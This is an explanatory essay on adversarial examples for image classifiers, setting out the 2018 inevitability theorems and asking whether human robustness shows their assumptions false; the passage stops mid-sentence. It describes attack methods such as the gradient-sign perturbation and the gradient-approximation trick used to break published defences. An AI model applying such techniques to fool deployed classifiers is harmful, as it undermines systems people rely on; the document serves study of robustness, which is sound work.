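# Does human vision refute the claim that adversarial examples are inevitable?

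## Adversarial examples and why human vision entered the argument

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a classifier give a wrong answer. In the best-known cases, a program that correctly names the object in a photograph names a different object after a change to the pixels that a person comparing the two versions can barely see. Researchers have known since 2013 that deep neural networks have this weakness, and they still have no general fix. In 2018 several groups of theorists proved that no general fix is possible under stated assumptions about the images, because every classifier then has adversarial examples of a given size. These results are called inevitability theorems below.

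People name the same photographs correctly. A common reply to the theorems is therefore that human vision is a robust classifier, so the theorems must assume something false about real images. How good that reply is depends on what the theorems assume and on whether people are as hard to fool as they seem.

### Images as points in a space

An image classifier is a rule that assigns one label from a fixed list to every image. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, wrote it as a function $f:\mathbb{R}^m \to \{1,\dots,k\}$, from lists of $m$ pixel values to $k$ labels. The rule may be a neural network, which turns pixel values into a label through many layers of simple arithmetic, using numerical weights learned from labelled examples. But the definition doesn't require a network. A person who names whatever appears on a screen also maps images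 to labels, though only roughly, because people get tired and change their minds. A theorem about "any classifier" is therefore also a theorem about people.

A digital image is a list of numbers. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, which makes 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. Common file formats store each one as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers usually divide by 255 so that every value lies between 0 and 1. Just as two numbers fix a point on a map, 3,072 numbers fix a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions, and the possible images of that size fill a cube with sides of length 1. Almost all of the cube is static, and recognisable photographs take up a tiny part of it. A classifier divides the cube into regions, one for each label. An adversarial example lies close to a correctly labelled image but across a border, in a region with the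 wrong label.

The 32 by 32 size comes from CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs in ten classes that researchers use for many of their tests. They also often use MNIST, which has greyscale images of handwritten digits at 28 by 28 pixels, and ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

"A short way" needs a measure, and there are several. A norm is a way to measure a change $z$ to the list of pixel values:

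- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, $\max_i |z_i|$.
- The ℓ2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length of the whole change, $\sqrt{\sum_i z_i^2}$.
- The ℓ0 norm is the number of values that change at all (strictly speaking it is not a norm, but everyone calls it one).

The perturbation size, ε, is the largest change that the attacker may make, in whichever norm the experimenter has chosen. Experiments on machines often use ℓ∞ with ε = 8/255, which lets every value move by up to 8 of its 255 steps. Much of the theory uses ℓ2. To get from one to the other, suppose the attacker uses the full allowance on all 3,072 values:

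$$\sqrt{3072 \times \left(\tfrac{8}{255}\right)^2} \;=\; \sqrt{3072}\times\tfrac{8}{255} \;\approx\; 55.4 \times 0.0314 \;\approx\; 1.74.$$

An ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 image allows an ℓ2 length of at most about 1.74, or about 3% of the cube's corner-to-corner diagonal of 55.4. Changing just three of the image's 3,072 values from 0 to 1 gives almost the same ℓ2 length (1.73), but it would put a few bright specks on the picture instead of a faint texture all over it. An ℓ2 length is also hard to interpret without knowing the image size. On a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 values, the same 8/255 limit allows an ℓ2 length of up to about 12.2.

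### A panda and a gibbon

Szegedy and colleagues took an image $x$ and a wrong label $l$, and looked for the smallest change $r$, measured in ℓ2, for which the classifier gave $f(x+r)=l$ and $x+r$ was still a valid image. They got AlexNet, an early deep network for ImageNet, to label photographs of various objects as "ostrich". The typical change was 0.0065 per pixel value, less than two of the 255 steps between the lowest and highest values.

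They also added random noise to MNIST digits. Noise with a standard deviation of 1, as large as the whole range from black to white, left the digits hardly readable, but the classifier still got 51% of them right. It got none of the adversarial digits right, although those had changed by only about 0.06 per pixel, so the direction of the change evidently matters far more than its size.

The standard illustration comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They took a photograph of a panda that GoogLeNet, another ImageNet network, labelled correctly. An ε of 0.007 in ℓ∞, which corresponds to the smallest step in an 8-bit image, was enough to turn the answer into "gibbon". The recipe fits on one line:

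$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

Here $J$ measures the error of a network with weights $\theta$ on an image $x$ with true label $y$. The gradient $\nabla_x J$ gives the direction in which changing each pixel value increases this error. The attacker moves every value by ε in its direction, in a single step.

Goodfellow and colleagues explained why such tiny changes can have a large effect by using a simple classifier that multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. If the $n$ weights have average magnitude $m$ and the attacker moves each value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the total shifts by $\varepsilon m n$. This shift grows with $n$, even though the ℓ∞ size of the change stays at ε. With 3,072 weights of magnitude 0.1 and ε = 8/255, the total moves by about 9.6. Changes of the same size with random signs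 would typically move it by about 0.17, because they mostly cancel. Deep networks are more complicated, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same attack to work, and the panda example suggests that they do.

### Attacks, defences and how to score them

The panda attack needs the gradient, which requires the network's weights. A white-box attack uses full knowledge of the target's internal workings, including any defence its owner has added. The usual white-box attack repeats the step above many times with smaller moves, and brings the image back within the permitted ε whenever a move takes it outside.

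An attacker without such access can compute a change against one system and try it on another. Such a change is called a transferred perturbation, and it works surprisingly often. Szegedy and colleagues computed changes against one small MNIST network and gave the altered images to a second network with a different number of units, which misclassified 20.3% of them. The second network made no errors on images altered with larger random noise. Transfer is important for the human case because nobody has access to a brain's weights.

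Adversarial training is the defence of training a network on attacked images until it labels them correctly. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it its standard form:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The inner maximum represents the attacker, who picks the worst permitted change $\delta$ to each image. The outer minimum represents the trainer, who picks the weights $\theta$ that minimize the average loss $L$ on the changed images.

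The score for a defended network is its robust accuracy, the share of test inputs it still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried at a given perturbation size. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues kept 46% accuracy under white-box attack and 64% under transferred perturbations. Because the score depends on which attacks have been tried, a stronger attack found later can lower it but never raise it. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) also warns that flawed tests can make a claimed guarantee invalid.

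### Five years of broken defences

Goodfellow and colleagues had already tried a simple kind of adversarial training in 2014. On MNIST, with an ε of 0.25, it cut the error rate under their one-step attack from 89.4% to 17.9%, but it failed once attackers used several steps. *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes how attackers also broke distilled networks, special activation functions and filters that clean the image before classification, all within a few years.

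The worst setback for defences came in February 2018, when Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) published *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. They examined nine defences that ICLR, a leading conference, had accepted that year and that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical guarantee. Seven of the nine worked by spoiling the gradient. Some passed the image through a filter that has no usable derivative, so an attacker could not follow the gradient to the adversarial examples, which still existed. Since the filter's output closely resembles its input, Athalye and colleagues ran the image through the filter as normal but computed the gradient as if the filter left the image unchanged. That and two related techniques broke six of the seven defences completely and one in part. Four fell to an accuracy of 0%. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues did not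 depend on spoiled gradients and held at 47%, on a dataset where undefended networks score 95%.

Later attacks have now bypassed more than 50 defences published at leading venues, according to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025). In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call robustness to small changes of this kind a toy problem and still describe it as "largely unsolved".

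After so many defenses had failed, it was natural to wonder whether a successful one was possible. Mądry and colleagues had noted the suspicion of an "inherent weakness" in 2017 but thought that secure networks were within reach. Shafahi and colleagues gave the failures as their reason for asking whether adversarial examples are inevitable, and they answered with one of the inevitability theorems.

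The failure of past defences is, on its own, weak evidence that robustness is impossible. As Athalye and colleagues point out, a defender has to show that no attack can succeed, while an attacker needs only one that does, so defences would keep failing for a long time even if good ones existed. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, give four possible explanations for the failures: no robust classifier exists; finding one takes too much training data; finding one takes too much computation; or researchers have not yet found the right algorithm. Only the first makes vulnerability inevitable for every classifier, and a single robust classifier, biological or artificial, would disprove it.

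### The brain as an existence proof

Human vision is the obvious candidate for a counterexample, and it has been part of the discussion from the start. Szegedy and colleagues found their examples surprising because people could hardly tell the altered image from the original. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still introduces the subject with two pictures that look identical to people. But if an adversarial example is defined as an altered image that people can't tell from the original, humans are robust by definition, and their robustness is no evidence against inevitability.

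Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, saw the problem and defined the term differently. Under their definition, an adversarial example must cause a mistake, but it doesn't have to be invisible or produce an answer that differs from a person's. Whether people have adversarial examples too is therefore an open question that can be tested. Their experiment found that perturbations transferred from computer vision models sway people who see an image for a fraction of a second.

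They also explained how the answer would affect machine learning research. Before anyone had written a program that could recognise objects, researchers believed one was possible because the brain recognises objects. Similarly, if we knew conclusively that the brain resists a certain class of adversarial examples, that would be an existence proof for a similar mechanism in machines. If we knew conclusively that such examples can fool the brain, research should perhaps shift from designing robust models to designing systems that are "secure despite including non-robust machine learning components".

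The first half of this conditional is stronger than the second. It is close to a deduction, provided one keeps the phrase "a certain class", because resisting changes computed against a neural network does not imply resisting every change of the same size. Knowing that a robust classifier exists also does not show how to build one. The second half is advice about where to put effort, and Elsayed and colleagues hedge it. A machine might be more robust than a person, so human failure would remove one reason for optimism without showing that the defenders' goal is unreachable.

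Combined with the inevitability theorems, this leaves three positions. The first is that no classifier can avoid being vulnerable where images meet the theorems' assumptions, and Shafahi and colleagues suspect that complex photographs may well meet them. The second is that human vision shows those assumptions are false of real images, because people, in the view of Bubeck and colleagues, seem to be robust classifiers with a low error rate. The third is that human vision is subject to the same bounds, so small changes that fool people exist too. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) raised this possibility when it extended its result to every classifier, "including the human visual system".

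## The case that every classifier must be vulnerable

None of the inevitability theorems of 2018 depends on how a classifier works, because they all rest on a fact about high-dimensional spaces. A border that cuts such a space into large pieces passes close to almost every point in it. If images fill the space evenly enough, almost every image lies near a border, wherever the borders are. Training can move a network's borders, and evolution may have placed those of human vision well, but on this argument neither can keep the borders away from most images.

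### Half a sphere, slightly enlarged

Extending the northern half of the Earth's surface 637 km past the equator, a tenth of the Earth's radius, increases its share of the surface from 50% to 55%. On a sphere in 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, extending one half by a tenth of the radius covers all but about one part in seven million of the surface.

That figure comes from a bound that Shafahi and colleagues take from the mathematics of the 1980s. On a sphere of radius 1 in $n$ dimensions, a half sphere enlarged by a distance ε covers at least this share of the surface:

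$$1-\sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{8}}\;\exp\!\Big(-\tfrac{n-1}{2}\,\varepsilon^2\Big).$$

The squares of a point's $n$ coordinates add up to 1, so a typical coordinate is about $1/\sqrt{n}$ in size. A point's height above the equator is one of its coordinates. In 3,072 dimensions this height is typically 0.018, and a step of 0.1 is more than five times as long. Nearly the whole surface therefore lies in a thin band around any equator.

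A classifier's regions need not be half spheres, but isoperimetry, the study of how much border a region of a given size must have, also applies to other shapes. Its oldest result is that a ball has the smallest surface of all bodies with the same volume. Paul Lévy first proved the version for the sphere, which says that among all regions covering half the sphere, the half sphere grows least when enlarged by a given distance. Ragged or scattered regions have more border and grow faster. So any region that covers at least half the sphere comes within 0.1 of all but one part in seven million of the sphere. This is an example of concentration of measure, the phenomenon that in many high-dimensional spaces, almost every point lies close to any set that is not very small.

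The cube of images behaves in much the same way. A simple classifier might call an image "bright" if its average value is above 0.5 and "dark" otherwise. If the images are static, with each of the 3,072 values drawn at random between 0 and 1, their averages typically differ from 0.5 by only about 0.005. An attacker can therefore change the answer for a typical image by moving every value by a little over one of the 255 steps, a change with an ℓ2 length of about 0.29. Nearly all static images lie within 1 of the border between bright and dark, although two of them are typically 22.6 apart.

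### The cube theorem, step by step

Shafahi and colleagues turned this into a theorem about classifiers. Images of a class $c$ follow a probability density on the cube, and the density bound $U$ is the highest value of that density. A class spread evenly over the whole cube has $U=1$, and one spread evenly over a tenth of it has $U=10$. The chance that a random image of the class lands in a given region is at most $U$ times the region's volume. An image of class $c$ has an adversarial example if the classifier assigns a label other than $c$ to some point within ε of the image.

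1. Take the region that the classifier labels $c$, and assume that it fills at most half of the cube. Only one class can fill more than half, so with ten classes the theorem covers at least nine.
2. The complement, where the classifier gives some other label, then fills at least half of the cube.
3. Enlarge the complement by ε. By an isoperimetric inequality for the cube, it now fills almost everything.
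4. The points still left over are the safe ones. The classifier labels them $c$, and also gives this label to every point within ε of them.
5. Multiply the volume of the safe points by $U$. This gives the largest share of the class's images that can be safe. The classifier gets all the others wrong already, or an attacker can make it do so with a change of at most ε.

The third step takes some work in a cube, because no single shape there plays the role of the half sphere. Shafahi and colleagues start from Gaussian space, where every coordinate follows its own bell curve and the slowest-growing shape is known to be a half space (everything on one side of a flat cut). They then turn a Gaussian vector into an evenly distributed point of the cube by applying the function $\Phi(z)$, the share of a bell curve that lies below $z$, to each coordinate. Because the slope of $\Phi$ is at most $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$,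 this map shrinks every distance by a factor of at least $\sqrt{2\pi}\approx 2.5$. A step of ε in the cube therefore reaches at least as much as a step of $\sqrt{2\pi}\,\varepsilon$ does in Gaussian space, so the volume of the safe points is at most $1-\Phi(\sqrt{2\pi}\,\varepsilon)$.

The tail of a bell curve beyond $x$ is smaller than $e^{-x^2/2}/(\sqrt{2\pi}\,x)$. Putting $x=\sqrt{2\pi}\,\varepsilon$ and multiplying by $U$ gives the result for ℓ2:

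$$\text{safe share of the class} \;\le\; U\,\frac{\exp(-\pi\varepsilon^2)}{2\pi\varepsilon}.$$

The paper mistakenly prints this simplified formula with $-2\pi\varepsilon^2$ in the exponent, because the last line of its proof uses $e^{-t^2}$ where the bell curve has $e^{-t^2/2}$. The printed version is false even for the bright-or-dark classifier. With ε = 1.74, about 8 parts in 10 billion of the cube are on the bright side and out of reach of the dark side, but the printed formula allows only 5. The lemma used to derive it is correct and gives the formula above.

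Now take images with 3,072 values and ten classes, each spread evenly over its own tenth of the cube, so that $U=10$. Let ε be 1.74, the greatest ℓ2 length that a change within the usual ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 can have. Then

$$10\times\frac{\exp(-\pi\times 1.74^2)}{2\pi\times 1.74}\;\approx\;10\times\frac{0.000074}{10.9}\;\approx\;0.00007.$$

For every possible classifier, all but about 7 in 100,000 images are misclassified or attackable. If the classifier also assigns only a tenth of the cube to the class, the unsimplified lemma lowers the share of safe images to about 1 in 12 million.

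The upper limit on the safe share falls quickly as ε grows. With $U=10$, the formula gives a limit above 1 at ε = 0.5, which is no restriction. At ε = 1 at most 6.9% of the images can be safe, and at ε = 1.5 at most 0.09%. The formula doesn't depend on the dimension $n$, although the cube's diagonal grows with $\sqrt{n}$. On a 224 by 224 colour image, a change of length 1.74 spread evenly over all the values would move each one by about one step out of 255. If classes in the larger cube still had $U=10$, a change of that length would be enough to attack almost every image.

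Shafahi and colleagues also prove a weaker theorem that needs no density bound. If a class occupies more than $\tfrac12\exp(-\pi\varepsilon^2)$ of the cube's volume, and the classifier assigns less than half of the cube to that class, then the class contains at least one attackable image. For ε = 1.74, the volume threshold is about 4 parts in 100,000.

### The choice of norm

The attack in the worked example has an ℓ2 length of at most 1.74, but it may change some pixel values by more than 8/255. Consider a classifier that only checks whether one pixel value is above 0.5. An ℓ2 change of 0.5 is enough to fool it on every image, because the attacker can put the whole change into that one value. Under an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, the attacker succeeds only on the 6% of evenly spread images where this value is already within 8/255 of 0.5. So no theorem can guarantee small ℓ∞ attacks on every classifier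 for images of this kind. Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge that their simplified ℓ∞ bound guarantees nothing at any interesting ε, and they know of sets that show the weakness is real rather than a flaw in the proof.

For ℓ0 attacks, which can change a few values by any amount, "Are adversarial examples inevitable?" proves that at most $2U\exp(-\varepsilon^2/n)$ of the images are safe. With $U=10$ and $n=3{,}072$ values, changing $\varepsilon=153$ of them (5%) leaves at most 1% of the images safe.

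### Four more theorems

An even spread over a tenth of the cube is a strange model of photographs. But other groups reached similar conclusions from quite different models, which strengthens the theorists' case.

The simplest model comes from *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018), first known as *Adversarial Spheres*. The task is to tell whether a point lies on a sphere of radius 1 or one of radius 1.3 with the same centre. In 500 dimensions, a network trained on 50 million points made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. An attack that slid points along the inner sphere still found mistakes, at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting points. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

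By their theorem, if a classifier correctly classifies a share $p$ of the inner sphere, the average distance from a point to the nearest mistake is at most of the order of $\Phi^{-1}(p)/\sqrt{n}$, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the bell-curve function above. An error rate of 1% in 500 dimensions gives a distance of about 0.10. Doubling that distance requires cutting the error rate to about 1.6 in a million. Gilmer and colleagues trained networks of three designs, and all were close to this limit, so on this task the networks were about as robust as their error rates allowed.

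*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) extends the result from the sphere to any space in which measure concentrates. A classifier's error region is the set of inputs it gets wrong. If half or more of all inputs lay farther than $b$ from this region, they would form a large set, so enlarging that set by $b$ would cover almost everything, including part of the error region. Some of those inputs would then lie within $b$ of a mistake, which is a contradiction. So more than half of all inputs are within $b$ of a mistake. These inputs also form a large set, so enlarging it by another short distance covers nearly all the rest.

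Inputs whose values are independent form one such space. If a classifier of 3,072 independent values has an error rate of 1%, an attacker who can change 169 of the values can raise that rate to at least 99%, according to the inequality that Mahloujifar and colleagues use for this case. Pixel values in a photograph are far from independent. Mahloujifar and colleagues think that natural spaces are more likely to be concentrated than not, but they leave open whether the space of real images is.

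A third model describes each class by its noise. Dohmatob (2018), in *Limitations of Adversarial Robustness*, assumed that the images of a class satisfy an inequality due to Michel Talagrand, which bell-shaped distributions and even spreads over a sphere do, among others. The inequality comes with a constant σ, the natural noise level of the class. For a classifier with error rate err on the class, the critical perturbation size is

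$$\varepsilon^{*}=\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(1/\mathrm{err})},$$

and beyond it robust accuracy is at most $\exp\!\big(-(\varepsilon-\varepsilon^{*})^2/2\sigma^2\big)$. With an error rate of 1%, $\varepsilon^{*}$ is about 3.0σ, and at 6.0σ the classifier's robust accuracy on that class is at most 1.2%. This is a small change. If σ is the standard deviation of independent noise on 3,072 values, the noise itself has a typical length of 55σ, about nine times that of the attack.

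Dohmatob also states a version for ℓ∞, in which the critical size is divided by the square root of the number of pixel values. The classifier that reads a single pixel value is a counterexample. If it errs whenever that value is more than 2.33σ above average, it errs 1% of the time. An ℓ∞ attack of size 0.11σ, twice the claimed critical size, raises this only to about 1.3%. The counterexample does not affect the ℓ2 result.

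Fawzi and colleagues came closest to real photographs. In their model a smooth function, such as a trained image generator, turns $d$ random numbers from a bell curve into an image. "Smooth" means that a change of length $t$ in the random numbers changes the image by at most $L\,t$. If no class takes up more than half of the images, then for any classifier the share of images whose answer changes within a distance η is at least

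$$1-\sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{2}}\;\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\eta^2}{2L^2}\Big).$$

For η = 2L this is 83%. Fawzi and colleagues scale the images so that their typical length is about $\sqrt{d}$. With $L=1$, a change of 2L is about a fifth of an image's typical length when $d=100$, and a fiftieth when $d=10{,}000$. The generator could also have produced the altered images, so a defender can't filter them out as unnatural. The result still holds if the generator is only close to the true distribution, but the bound on the average distance grows by the size of the mismatch.

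They also proved that adversarial examples transfer. If two classifiers disagree on a share δ of the images, then for at least 83% − 2δ of all images (73% when δ = 5%), there is a change of length 2L that alters both answers. The two classifiers could be a person and an accurate network, provided the model of the images holds.

Fawzi and colleagues then estimated the bound for CIFAR-10, using a generator with 100 random inputs. They found that, for a quarter of the images, every classifier must change its answer within a distance of a tenth of the image's ℓ2 length. For a uniform mid-grey CIFAR-10 image, that distance would be 2.8. But the adversarially trained network they tested changed its answer on a quarter of the images within 0.2% of their length, a fiftieth of the distance the bound allows. By these estimates, the theorem limits how robust any classifier can be, but it doesn't explain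 why present networks are so fragile.

| Theorem | Assumption about the images | Conclusion | Must the classifier already make errors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shafahi and colleagues | The class has density at most $U$ in the cube | At most $U\exp(-\pi\varepsilon^2)/(2\pi\varepsilon)$ of the class is safe in ℓ2 | No |
| Fawzi and colleagues | A smooth function of bell-curve random numbers generates the images | A change of 2L alters the answer for at least 83% of images if no class exceeds half | No |
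| Gilmer and colleagues | Points lie evenly on two concentric spheres | The average distance to an error shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$ at a fixed error rate | Yes |
| Mahloujifar and colleagues | The images form any concentrated space | Small changes raise a constant error rate to almost 100% | Yes, but an appendix treats changes of answer without errors |
| Dohmatob | Each class satisfies Talagrand's inequality with noise level σ | Robust accuracy collapses a little beyond $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(1/\mathrm{err})}$ | Yes |

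Theorems that require a classifier to make some errors don't apply to a perfect one. Such a classifier exists for the two-spheres problem, where Gilmer and colleagues trained a network with a well-chosen built-in formula that classified every point correctly and had no adversarial examples. Outside such toy problems, the requirement is mild. In Dohmatob's formula, cutting the error rate from 1% to one in a million raises the critical size only from 3.0σ to 5.3σ. People sometimes misname photographs, so human vision meets the requirement too.

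Shafahi and colleagues and Fawzi and colleagues don't need to assume that the classifier makes errors, because they count any change of label as a successful attack. This makes their theorems more general, but it also makes their definition of an adversarial example easier to meet. In the example with ten classes that fill the cube, a perfect classifier can be attacked on almost every image, yet every altered image that gets a new label belongs to the new class. It is doubtful that such images should be called adversarial examples, and this matters a great deal when human judgments define the correct labels.

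### Theorems about particular networks

Some later results concern neural networks specifically rather than classifiers in general. In *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples*, Shamir, Safran and colleagues (2019) objected that arguments from concentration show only that some other class is nearby, whereas real attackers can usually choose which wrong answer they get. The concentration theorems also require large classes, and real photographs might lie far from the border of a network's region for their class.

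Their own argument concerns networks built from ReLU units, which replace negative numbers by zero. Such a network is linear within each small patch of the input space. With $m$ classes it produces $m$ scores, and changing about $m$ input values is typically enough to push all the scores in any desired direction. The attacker moves from patch to patch, always changing the same input values, until the scores equal those of an image from the target class. On MNIST, which has 784 pixels and ten classes, changing one set of 11 pixels could turn a confident answer for one digit into a confident answer for any other. But the analysis allows pixel values outside the range from black to white, so it doesn't apply directly to images.

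The newest theorem, from *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (February 2026), covers convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image. The weights are random, as they are before training, and the network chooses between two labels by the sign of a single output. With a probability of at least 95%, one gradient step on the input flips the sign. For an input with $N$ values, most of them not close to zero, the step's length is about $1/\sqrt{N}$ of the input's length, times a constant that depends on the network's design. With 3,072 values, $1/\sqrt{N}$ is 1.8%. Up to constants, no smaller change would flip the sign in general, since even a random linear classifier requires a change of this order.

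The proof shows that, with high probability, the output is no larger than some constant $a$ and its gradient at the input is at least some constant $C$. Within a distance of $2a/C$ of the input, the gradient also changes by no more than $C/3$, so it stays at $2C/3$ or more. An attacker who follows the gradient downhill for that distance therefore lowers the output by at least $4a/3$, which is more than $a$, so a positive output becomes negative.

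Earlier work had proved similar results for random fully connected networks. A first result for convolutional networks appeared in 2025, but it required larger perturbations and gave no method for finding them. The 2026 theorem removes both limits but assumes a fixed number of layers, smooth units and layers that don't widen much from one to the next. Its advantage over the 2018 theorems is that it assumes nothing about how images are distributed, but it covers only one class of networks, and only before training. It therefore can't show that a trained network or a brain must be vulnerable.

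### Shafahi and colleagues' own verdict

Shafahi and colleagues call the question in their title "an ill-posed one" rather than answering yes. Every classification problem has some limit on robustness, since a large enough change can turn any image into any other. The limit depends on the distribution of the images, what the attacker may do and the norm. Nobody knows the exact distribution of real images, so nobody can calculate the limit for photographs. Shafahi and colleagues suspect, however, that for complex images it is "far worse than our intuition tells us".

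They also list ways a classifier might still resist attack. It could answer "don't know" on most of the cube and keep its labels for small regions, though an attacker could then push images into the "don't know" region. Compressing images before classifying them might help if it loses little accuracy and doesn't raise $U$ much. Adversarial examples might also exist but be too hard to compute, although *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) shows that an attacker can find them in polynomial time when the inputs have independent values. *Can We Rely on AI?* (Higham, 2023) treats the theorems as a guide for designing robust classifiers, which have to make one of the theorems' assumptions fail, for example by reducing the number of independent directions in which the inputs vary.

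The most important exception to this argument is a very large $U$. In the worked example, if the classes were so tightly packed that $U$ exceeded about 150,000, the bound would rise above 1 and rule nothing out.

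## The case that human vision shows the assumptions to be false

Nobody has calculated U for photographs, so the cube theorem alone does not settle how vulnerable a classifier of photographs has to be. Critics of the inevitability claim think that human vision settles it. They reason from a fact about people to a fact about images:

1. If the images of a class have a certain property P, then every classifier is vulnerable on that class to changes of size ε.
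2. A person who labels images is a classifier.
3. People are not vulnerable to changes of size ε when they label photographs.
4. Therefore photographs do not have property P.

The argument is valid and its opening conditional is a proved theorem, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject one of the two claims about people. P stands for a different assumption in each theorem. In Shafahi and colleagues' theorem, P is the assumption that the images have a density that never exceeds some moderate U. In Fawzi and colleagues' theorem, it is the assumption that the images could have been produced by a smooth generator, which stretches distances by no more than a small factor L.

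Bubeck and colleagues made this argument in May 2018, three months after Fawzi and colleagues published their theorem. They wrote that since people seem to be robust, a generator that fits real images may need a "prohibitively large" L. A large L weakens the theorem's guarantee. With 100 random inputs and L = 5, the change of length 2L that the theorem guarantees is as long as the typical image itself, which is too large to count as a small perturbation.

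In *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019) repeated the argument and added that people seem to be *efficient* robust classifiers. They also constructed artificial tasks for which robust classifiers exist but none runs in a reasonable time. If people are robust, classifying photographs is not such a task, since a person names a picture almost at once.

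### People as classifiers

The theorems cover any rule that gives every image one label. *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations* (2021) treats a person as such a rule by describing a room that contains the person and a monitor. The monitor shows an image, and the room outputs the label the person chooses. Anyone could build this room. People do label the same image differently on different days, but taking each person's most frequent answer to an image would give a fixed rule.

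The argument from human vision works only if people could have misclassified the images. Some theorists have modelled people in a way that excludes this possibility. In *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers Against Adversarial Examples*, Wang, Gao and Qi (2016) treat human annotators as an "oracle", which supplies the correct labels and is free of noise by definition. They count an altered image as adversarial only if the oracle's answer stays the same, so no image can be adversarial for the oracle. Human robustness would then be true by definition, and it would imply nothing about photographs.

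With such a person in the room, it seems safe to claim that people are classifiers, but it is much harder to establish that they are robust.

### Bananas and crocodiles

The firmest statement that people are robust comes from two vision scientists, Wichmann and Geirhos (2023). In *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, they list human adversarial vulnerability among the "myths" of their field and write that "there are no known adversarial examples for the human visual system". They are disputing the idea that neural networks see as people do, and argue that if only networks are vulnerable, the two must process images differently.

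Wichmann and Geirhos set a strict standard for what counts as an adversarial example for people. Given an arbitrary image that the viewer labels correctly, a tiny change must make the viewer name any other class chosen in advance. Changes of at most 0.01 per pixel value (an ℓ∞ limit of 0.01) were enough to make ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet network, label a photograph of bananas as a baseball, a power drill or a crocodile. They believe that no change of that size could make a person take the bananas for a crocodile, and they call this the crocodile conjecture. To test it, they propose a forced choice between "banana" and "crocodile" under the same limit, with the viewer looking directly at the picture for at least 100 to 200 milliseconds.

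Their main reason is that people recognise objects by shape, and altering the pixels slightly can't change an outline much. Their evidence for the claim about shape comes from an earlier experiment in which they gave the outline of one object the surface of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People who saw such a picture for 200 milliseconds nearly always named the shape. Networks trained on ImageNet leaned towards the texture, by 57% to 83% depending on the design.

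Wichmann and Geirhos also do not count hard photographs, ambiguous drawings such as the duck-rabbit, or visual illusions as adversarial examples. These are all special pictures, whereas an attacker can fool a network on practically any picture. This distinction seems right, and it counts against loosely calling illusions "adversarial examples for people".

But the crocodile conjecture is not the claim that the argument against the theorems needs. The conjecture could be true and people could still be exactly as vulnerable as the theorems require, for three reasons:

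- The conjecture limits the change in ℓ∞, and no theorem guarantees small ℓ∞ attacks on every classifier of images in the cube. On a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a limit of 0.01 allows an ℓ2 length of up to 3.9. An attacker with an ℓ2 limit of 3.9 could put all of it into one small patch.
- The conjecture is about turning a banana into something as remote as a crocodile. The cube theorem promises only that *some* other label lies nearby, and "plantain" would do.
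- The cube theorem covers only labels that fill at most half of the cube. In a choice between two labels, a viewer might answer "banana" to most of the static, and then the theorem guarantees nothing about pictures of bananas.

Wichmann and Geirhos concede that, on whether people have adversarial examples, "strictly speaking the answer is unknown". The usual search methods don't work on people, because their answers vary, depend on what they saw before and come without a gradient. So the lack of known examples is weaker evidence of robustness in people than it would be in a network.

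Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, do make the claim in the norm that the theorems use. They describe people as "capable of very good (albeit imperfect)" robust accuracy against ℓ2 attacks on natural images, but they offer this as an observation rather than a measurement.

### How tightly packed the images have to be

If people are robust, the formula of Shafahi and colleagues lets us determine how much that reveals about photographs. They did not work out either of the two cases that follow.

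In the first case, people still label 90% of a class of CIFAR-10 images correctly after the worst possible change of ℓ2 length 1.74. At least 90% of the class is then safe, and the formula for the safe share can be turned round to give a minimum for U:

$$U \;\ge\; 0.9\times\frac{2\pi\times 1.74}{\exp(-\pi\times 1.74^2)}\;\approx\;130{,}000.$$

A U this large is easy to reach in 3,072 dimensions. Suppose six particular pixels are always dark in a class of pictures, meaning that their 18 colour values stay below 0.5, while the other 3,054 values can be anything. The class then fits into a part of the cube with volume $1/2^{18}$, so its U is at least 262,144. This is also true of larger pictures. On a 224 by 224 colour image, 90% accuracy at the corresponding ℓ2 length of 12.2 would require a U of about $10^{204}$, which a class reaches if about 680 of its 150,528 values stay in half of their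 range.

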